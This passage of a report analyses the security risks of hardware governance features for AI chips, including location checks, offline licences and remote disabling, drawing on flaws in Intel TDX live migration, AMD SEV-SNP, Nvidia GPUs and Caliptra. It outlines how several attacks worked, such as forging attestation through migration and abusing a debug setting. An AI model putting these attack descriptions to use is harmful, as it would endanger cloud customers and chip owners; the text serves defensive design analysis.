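| Length of review | Nine months | Four months | About five months |
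| Confirmed flaws | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Of which related to live migration | Not yet a feature | 4 | 3 |
| Highest severity score | None assigned | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Live migration was involved in seven of the eleven flaws in version 1.5. That share probably makes live migration look worse than it is compared with the rest of the code, because both teams focused on what was new and Google had already searched the older parts. The 2023 and 2025 totals are also hard to compare, because Google's reviewers had no TDX machine in 2023, while in 2025 they had one and also used a language model to look for bugs.

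Two of the flaws were clearly serious. Hania and colleagues described how a host could use migration to forge an attestation report. The host creates its own virtual machine and a malicious helper that hands over the migration key. It exports the virtual machine, decrypts its records, replaces the measurement with that of the hospital's virtual machine, and imports the result. The TDX module then signs a report that describes the hospital's virtual machine, and the hospital sends its secret to the attacker.

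Customers who had never allowed migration were just as exposed. The TDX module checked for permission to migrate when the host exported a virtual machine, but not when the host imported one. The host could therefore give the forged machine the hospital's settings, including the one that forbids migration. This strongly supports the critics, because an optional feature can harm people who have turned it off.

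Google's reviewers found the other serious flaw, CVE-2025-30513, after Intel had fixed the first. Importing a virtual machine's settings takes long enough that the TDX module sometimes pauses to let the host do other work. During a pause, a malicious host could send the module a request to set up the same virtual machine from scratch, with debugging turned on and a deliberate mistake elsewhere. The module rejected the request because of the mistake, but only after turning debugging on. It then continued the import without checking that setting again.

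With debugging on, the host could read and change everything in the virtual machine. The host did not need a second server, because it could start a migration from one machine to itself and leave it unfinished. CRN's *Intel* quotes Google's researchers as saying that this would have let an untrusted operator completely compromise TDX's guarantees. The flaw affected only virtual machines that allowed migration, and customers can check the attestation report to see whether theirs do. Google found no sign that anyone had used any of the five flaws against its customers.

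Live migration therefore added a lot of code and caused serious flaws, but it did not expose TDX to attack from the internet. All eleven flaws in version 1.5 are classed as "local" attacks, and ten require high privileges. Hania and colleagues describe the attack that comes closest to being remote. A malicious customer rents a virtual machine that allows migration and waits for the cloud company to move it, while a compromised computer on the company's network alters the data in transit. This attacker needs access to the company's internal network but not control of the hypervisor.

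Software voltage control, which Plundervolt exploited, is a second case. It was much simpler than live migration, but dangerous because it controlled the processor's physical operation. It too had no network path of its own.

### Features that close more than they open

Some added code makes attacks harder. Intel fixed the debugging flaw by adding a state to the TDX module that blocks the set-up request once an import has begun. The patch made the module slightly longer but removed a route that attackers could use to reach every migratable virtual machine.

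Nvidia's GPU firewall also reduced the attack surface, on a larger scale, by hiding more than 99 percent of the H100's readable register fields from the host. Each of those fields had been a possible exit point for data. The count doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do with each field, but the firewall would need very serious flaws of its own to cancel out the reduction.

Gu and colleagues say that the rest of Nvidia's confidential mode broadens the attack surface, because Nvidia added protection on top of older mechanisms to keep existing programs working. A single feature can therefore shrink the attack surface in some parts and enlarge it in others.

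CNAS (2024) cites the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops, a security module unrelated to Intel's enclaves. It ensures that a device runs only legitimate firmware and a legitimate operating system. The module adds code but makes it much harder for an intruder to replace the operating system. CNAS contrasts it with the Clipper chip to argue that hardware controls can be good or bad. CNAS supports using such controls to govern AI, so it naturally picked a success, but a claim that every added feature enlarges the attack surface still has to account for successes like this one.

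Other features add little to the attack surface because they reuse an existing connection, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says of location checks. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence works this way. According to NVIDIA, a small program on each server collects the GPU's attestation evidence and sends it to the company's existing attestation service, daily or on demand. The program also reports temperatures, power use and errors. It cannot change the server's settings, and its source code is public.

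How much a location-checking program enlarges the attack surface depends on the server's existing connections. If the server already sends attestation evidence over the internet, the extra exposure is mostly the program itself and the additional data it sends. A server with no outside connection would need a new one, but some AI developers want to isolate their servers to protect their models. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict between isolation and location checks as an open research question.

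### Ten features with a 2 percent risk

Simple arithmetic seems to favour the critics. Suppose a chip has ten governance features, and each has a 2 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, independently of the others. Each feature is then sound with a probability of 98 percent. The chance that at least one of them is flawed is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18 percent, nine times the risk from one feature. The 2 percent is invented, and the record of live migration suggests that it is far too low for a complicated feature. If each feature had a 20 percent chance of a flaw, the chance of at least one would be 89 percent.

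But a remote attacker might not be able to exploit most of these flaws. If only one of the ten features accepts network traffic, the chance of a remotely exploitable flaw is back to 2 percent. If three do, it is about 6 percent.

The possible damage makes an even bigger difference. Suppose each of ten features has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw. Nine can only send reports, and a flaw in any of them would cost the owner $1 million. The tenth can shut down every chip in a data centre, and a flaw in it would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is 9 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $180,000, from the nine reporting features and 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million, from the tenth. Removing the tenth feature alone would cut the total expected loss by more than 99 percent.

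Real features are not independent. If all ten use the same code to read messages, a flaw in that code affects all of them. Sharing code makes a chip less likely to have any flaw, but a flaw in the shared code does more damage. Shared privileges can also spread damage. If a reporting feature runs in the same privileged mode as the shutdown feature, as Intel's start-up modules did, an attacker who breaks into the reporting feature may gain the power to shut down the chip. The $1 million estimate for the reporting feature would then be far too low.

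### Four governance features compared

O'Gara and colleagues explain how location checks, offline licences and workload reports could work. Remote disabling has received less technical attention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one version, in which a special processor on the chip needs a steady supply of signed certificates from another party. NVIDIA states that its GPUs have no kill switches, so this feature would have to be built from scratch.

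| | Location check | Workload report | Offline licence | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code | Software that answers timing checks; can reuse attestation | Usage meters and software that signs their readings | Licence reader, usage meter and a limiter | A separate processor and its firmware |
| Network path | Needed for each check | Needed to send reports remotely | None | Needed for regular renewals |
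| Authority over the chip | None | None, but may examine the owner's work | Slows or stops it when the licence runs out | Stops it |
| Who holds the private keys | The chip | The chip | The licence issuer | The party that issues certificates |

In O'Gara and colleagues' design for a location check, the chip itself opens an encrypted connection to the timing servers, so it does not have to accept connections from unknown machines. An attacker would first have to take over one of those servers or find a flaw in the connection software. The attacker would also need a way to get from the software that answers the check into more privileged parts of the machine, since the check itself cannot switch anything off.

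The danger of disabled chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cites as an objection to location checks, therefore comes mainly from adding a kill switch to those checks.

The more likely failure is a bypass with a stolen signing key, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies as the main security problem. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which would leave no key to steal (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*). They re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. The method would need to work on far more chips to be useful, and measuring a GPU's hardware may require more access than checking a signature.

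Some of the attack surface would also be outside the chip. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single organisation know where each chip is supposed to be, and that a certified third party run the servers. An intruder who broke into these systems could learn where many chips are without attacking any of them.

The risk of a workload report depends on how much it has to cover. A chip can report how much computing it did by counting its clock cycles and signing the total, which reveals little and needs no access to the owner's data. But showing that a training dataset contained nothing about building weapons requires software that examines the dataset. O'Gara and colleagues suggest running such checks inside a TEE, so that the regulator sees only the result. An attacker who broke that TEE, as researchers have done with every major design, might be able to read the data.

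**Remote disabling** is the only one of the four features that combines a regular network connection with the power to stop the chip. An attacker might not need a flaw in it. If the chip stops when certificates no longer arrive, someone could shut it down by flooding the issuer's servers with traffic or cutting the connection to them. The issuer could reduce this risk by making each certificate last longer, but then a smuggled chip would also keep running for longer.

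Unlike the certificate design, a kill switch that waits for a shutdown command leaves the chip running when its connection is cut, which helps smugglers. Anyone who stole the key that signs the commands could also shut down other people's chips, and if one key worked for every chip of that type, a single theft could stop them all. In the certificate design, a stolen signing key could only be used to keep chips running that should have stopped.

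Flaws could also be hard to fix. Software for a location check is fairly easy to update, but a mistake in a dedicated processor may be permanent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could force owners to replace millions of expensive chips. It adds that chipmakers do not seem to have leading outside experts attack most high-performance chips before release.

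Offline licensing is the clearest example of a feature that does not enlarge the remotely exploitable attack surface. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can change, and uses it to check the signature on each licence file the owner loads. It also checks that the licence is for that chip and that the licence number is not lower than that of the last licence the chip used. The chip can do all this without being connected to anything.

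A licence still adds to the attack surface in Manadhata and Wing's broader sense, because the file is an untrusted data item. The code that reads it could have a flaw, but to exploit it a stranger would have to trick the owner into loading a malicious file. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could also issue a licence with a tiny allowance and an extremely high number, and a chip that accepted it might reject the owner's genuine licences. They would still have to get the file onto the chip.

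An offline licence that fails can therefore do nearly as much damage as remote disabling, but outsiders have far fewer ways to make it fail. That advantage depends on the owner loading licences by hand. A small allowance gives a regulator tighter control but forces the owner to renew more often. O'Gara and colleagues mention schemes covering hundreds of thousands of chips, and an owner with that many would want to download and install licences automatically, which would give the licences a network path.

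## What lowers the risk of a privileged hardware feature?

Keeping licences off the network can limit the harm from a flaw. Designers also have more general remedies, and the table shows which of the attacks described above each remedy would probably have stopped.

| Remedy | Would probably have stopped | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give each component only the privileges it needs | BreakFAST | May need new hardware |
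| Prove that firmware matches its specification | Both serious live-migration flaws in TDX | Expert work after every update |
| Use a language that rules out memory errors | The driver bugs behind GPUBreach | Rewriting code and retraining staff |
| Publish the root of trust's design | No attack for certain | Attackers can read it too |
| Check that memory contents are current | Battering RAM, DDRop | Slower memory, and less of it |
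| Hide ciphertext from the hypervisor | Leaks like CipherLeaks in the rest of memory | Needs newer processors |

### Fewer privileges and less trusted code

Giving AMD's security processor lower privileges for routine requests should stop BreakFAST, but according to XCA this may require new hardware. AMD could instead lock the address ranges that the hypervisor moved in that attack. It would have to do so before any untrusted code runs, cover units missing from the public documentation, and prevent the security processor from treating a locked range as memory. AMD (2026) describes one of the BreakFAST flaws as a missing lock, which suggests that it chose locking.

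Less trusted code also means fewer places for a flaw. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), its counterpart to SEV-SNP and TDX, leaves memory allocation and scheduling to the untrusted hypervisor, and a small piece of trusted firmware only checks the hypervisor's requests. In contrast, the new features in Intel's TDX 1.5 added nearly 35,000 lines of trusted code. Cloud companies want those features, so leaving them out would make TDX less useful to them. A setting that turns a feature off helps only if it blocks all of the feature's code, and Intel's setting for live migration did not.

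### What has been proved about Arm's firmware

Formal verification produces a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every input, whereas testing tries the program on only some inputs.

*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that an early prototype of Arm's firmware keeps virtual machines' data private and intact. The proof starts with an idealised machine that stores each virtual machine's private data in physically separate memory, out of the host's reach. It then shows, through 43 layers of increasing detail, that the firmware protects data as well as the ideal machine does. Anyone relying on the result has to check only about 200 lines of specification, because the computer checks the rest.

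The proof does not cover side channels, fault injection or physical attacks such as replay. It has also had little practical testing, since XCA knew of no commercially available processor with CCA when it published BreakFAST in May 2026. Arm has separately verified the firmware's specification, according to Vafeiadi Bila (2024). In *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied another tool, because a single one can miss bugs, and found places where the code did not meet its specification.

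Attempting a proof of this kind for TDX would probably have exposed both serious live-migration flaws, because one let the host change a measurement, the other let it read private memory, and neither is possible on an ideal machine. It would not have exposed Foreshadow, because that fault was in the processor underneath the firmware.

Columbia Engineering acknowledges that programmers have to adapt such proofs whenever the firmware changes. Code that wasn't written with proof in mind is even harder to verify. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* reports that when Google's reviewers ran a standard verification tool on the TDX module, all the tool's memory-safety warnings were false alarms.

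A "verified" label can also cover less than a buyer assumes. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) described five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for formal verification. Symbolic Software says Cryspen accused it of acting in bad faith.

### Nvidia and SPARK

Nvidia uses a more limited form of proof for some of its firmware, which it writes in the programming language SPARK. The programmer states conditions inside the code, and tools try to prove that they always hold. SPARK could have prevented the driver bug behind GPUBreach, because the tools would have had to prove that a message never exceeds the 16 blocks that fit in the driver's buffer. They could not have proved this without a check on the message's size, so the programmer would have had to add one.

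Nvidia tried the SPARK programming language in late 2018. In three months, a small team converted nearly all the code of two programs to SPARK, including a root of trust for several other security processors. According to *NVIDIA*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, Nvidia now uses the language for boot code and for checking GPU firmware before it runs. In most of this work, Nvidia proves only that errors such as overflows cannot happen. For a few components, it also proves that the code does what its specification requires.

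Using SPARK seems to slow development only modestly. One Nvidia manager had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but called the actual delay "a minor annoyance". An engineer who compared SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C saw no difference in speed. Both were talking about small, carefully chosen pieces of code. Each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 control processors, and AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) describes the use of SPARK only in selected modules. When SPARK code calls a function written in C, engineers still have to test what the function returns.

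Moy's *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link* reports that Nvidia's attack team compared three SPARK projects with six in C or C++ and found fewer flaws in the SPARK ones. The flaws it did find there were "deeper", in the design or in the connection between software and hardware. Moy works for AdaCore and nine projects is a small sample, but the pattern is plausible. In 2021 the team set out to attack SPARK firmware and instead found a weakness in the processor's instruction set, according to AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021).

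### Caliptra, an open root of trust

Outsiders cannot inspect much of the code TEEs depend on. For example, Google's reviewers could not examine the Intel code that checks how a TDX machine is configured, because Intel did not provide it. Caliptra is an industry project to publish the root of trust, the first component to run. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the goal is to define core functions for the main chip of every device in a cloud data centre.

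Openness has not prevented serious flaws in Caliptra. In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed CVE-2026-11835, which lets an attacker swap the firmware after Caliptra has checked it but before it is loaded. Attestation then keeps reporting the firmware that passed the check, so the customer sees nothing wrong. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass* (2026) explains that the attacker must already control another microcontroller on the chip.

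The flaw is in Caliptra's boot code, which nobody can change in a finished chip. It affects only versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835*. ABI Research had expected adoption to speed up in 2026 but knew of no announced product lines, so the flaw may have been found before many chips contained it. That would be a good argument for openness. By contrast, AMD's Milan processors were already in customers' servers when researchers showed how to exploit their closed boot code.

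Caspia Technologies (2026) says its AI-assisted tool found 10 critical problems and more than 50 high-priority ones in Caliptra's hardware design. Caspia was advertising the tool and gave details of only one type of problem, so these figures are hard to assess. Published code also helps attackers. For example, AMD's source code helped researchers break SEV-SNP's start-up.

### Integrity trees and ciphertext hiding

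Battering RAM and DDRop worked because server processors cannot distinguish old encrypted data from new. An integrity tree solves this by keeping a counter for each block of memory. The processor raises the counter at every write and stores an authentication code calculated from the data and the counter.

Suppose the hospital's program writes "access allowed" when the counter is 7 and later replaces it with "access blocked" at 8. If an interposer discards the second write, the processor reads data whose code matches 7 instead of 8, and it stops. The attacker might also restore the old counter, since counters are stored in ordinary memory too. A second level of counters therefore protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on up to a counter inside the chip.

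The original SGX used such a tree for its small protected memory. A simplified tree shows why it is harder to use on a server. Suppose each block has 64 bytes and each 64-byte node of the tree holds eight counters. For 128 megabytes, or about 2 million blocks, the tree needs seven levels. A terabyte has about 17 billion blocks and needs 12. The counters take up

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the size of the data, or about 146 gigabytes per terabyte. One read could require 12 more, although the processor can avoid many of them by keeping recently used counters in its cache. De Meulemeester and colleagues attribute the missing protection on servers to the need to handle large cloud workloads.

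If the processor also uses the integrity tree's counters in its encryption, as the original SGX did, the same data no longer produces the same ciphertext each time it is written. That would also have blocked WireTap and TEE.fail. An integrity tree would not have stopped CacheWarp, because the writes it discarded never left the chip, and it did not protect SGX from Foreshadow.

AMD's ciphertext hiding, which Shen and Qin list among the features added after Milan, is a lower-overhead but weaker measure. It stops the hypervisor from watching for repeated values, but the ciphertext still repeats on the memory bus, where the TEE.fail attack read it. It also did not stop Mior, which attacked the reverse map table instead.

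### Choices for governance features

A governance feature can avoid flaws like the one in MegaRAC by accepting no outside commands. It can either open every connection itself or have none. The regulator then cannot reach a chip that its owner has unplugged, so it has to treat silence as a reason to inspect.

If the hardware restricts a feature to reporting data, an attacker who hijacks it can only use it to spy. The readings can still reveal secrets. PLATYPUS, for example, recovered cryptographic keys from an energy meter. Reporting one total per day would reveal far less than a stream of precise measurements.

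If a regulator insists on being able to disable chips, the chip could require signatures from several independent organisations. Suppose three out of five must sign, and each organisation has a 5 percent chance of losing its key to a thief. The chance that thieves obtain at least three keys is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they would not be if all five organisations used the same faulty signing software. The arrangement also lets any three organisations block a justified order. And it does nothing about a flaw in the code that checks the signatures.

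Each order must also name the chip it applies to. Caliptra had a related flaw in the signed tokens that unlock a chip for debugging. DevGuard's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) explains that someone with access to the signing service could unlock a device other than the intended one. The flaw is rated only 1.8 out of 10 for severity, but the same flaw in a disabling order could shut down the wrong company's chips.

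Designers have to plan for stolen keys before they manufacture a chip. A chip that permanently trusts one public key cannot recover if someone steals the matching private key. Designers could instead have the chip store several public keys, keep the matching private keys in different places, and include a counter that permanently retires a key. Letting the chip accept new keys later is riskier. One of the two BadFuse methods burned the attacker's public key into an AMD processor, which then accepted malicious firmware with a higher version number.

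Attestation keys need a different plan, because each chip holds its own private key. Regulators could keep a list of accepted chips and set a deadline in advance for rejecting vulnerable ones. A short deadline would lock out honest owners still waiting for an update, while a long one would leave chips exposed for months, as happened after ÆPIC Leak.

### AI and the search for flaws

In 2025 Google's reviewers used the company's language model, Gemini, to search the TDX module for code that could leak secrets through transient execution. Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates, and the team took three days to narrow the rest to 16 credible cases. Intel had already fixed nine of these, two were not exploitable on current hardware, and five were new. In searches for other types of bug, Gemini sometimes missed a safety check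 on the line just before the code it flagged.

AI models improved quickly after that review. In February 2026, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (Schneier on Security) quoted a report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws, some decades old, in heavily tested software. In April, Intel announced that it would use a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, to scan drivers and firmware and to explore some hardware (Manoharan, *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, 2026).

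The clearest case in firmware is CVE-2026-97631, a faulty length calculation in EDK II, the open-source code that underlies most servers' boot firmware. The flaw dates from April 2008. Google's AI system found it in May 2026, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it independently in early September from the source code alone. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that someone who can reach a server while it boots over a network can crash it by sending oversized error messages. An attacker who knows the exact firmware version may also be able to run code before the operating system loads. Google's engineers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot on.

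This may let a network attacker into the boot firmware, the fourth level of access, but only while the server is starting that way. The flaw scores 9.5 out of 10, and there were no reports of attacks by early December.

Finding the flaw was much faster than fixing it on real machines. EDK II's developers merged a correction on 15 October, and the server maker HPE dated its first updates 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) says the fix could take months to reach servers.

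Flaws in permanent code can't be fixed after a chip is made. Suppose a chip stays in use for six years and its permanent boot code contains one flaw that outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding each year. The chance that they find it while the chip is in use is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. If AI raises the yearly chance to 20 percent, the total rises to about 74 percent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why designers should keep permanent code very short and use the best available AI models to look for flaws in it before manufacture.

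AI could also make old security notices more useful to attackers. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's firmware to turn a brief notice from 2021 into a working attack, and a capable model might do much of that work.

### Errors nobody has thought of

All of these remedies may miss a design error that nobody has imagined. A proof covers only what people thought to specify. If Intel had proved its SGX software correct in 2015, the proof would have assumed that a failed memory access returns no data, and Foreshadow would still have worked because that assumption was false. AI models trained on known flaws may miss the same kinds of errors that people miss.

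The objection is right about proofs, but outside reviewers do catch some design errors. Hania and colleagues noticed circular reasoning in Intel's live migration. The design could fail even if every line of code was correct, because customers could trust the helper virtual machine only if its attestation data was genuine, and during migration only the helper protected that data.

Other remedies can limit the damage even from errors that nobody foresaw. Lower privileges would probably have blocked BreakFAST even though AMD did not know that the hypervisor could redirect the security processor's writes. But this defence works only if designers use it consistently, and AMD did not.

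Leaving a capability out is more reliable than trying to secure it. If a governance feature cannot stop the chip, an attacker who finds a flaw in its signature checks can't use the feature to shut the chip down. The attacker might still cut the power through the server's management controller, but that risk exists with or without the feature.
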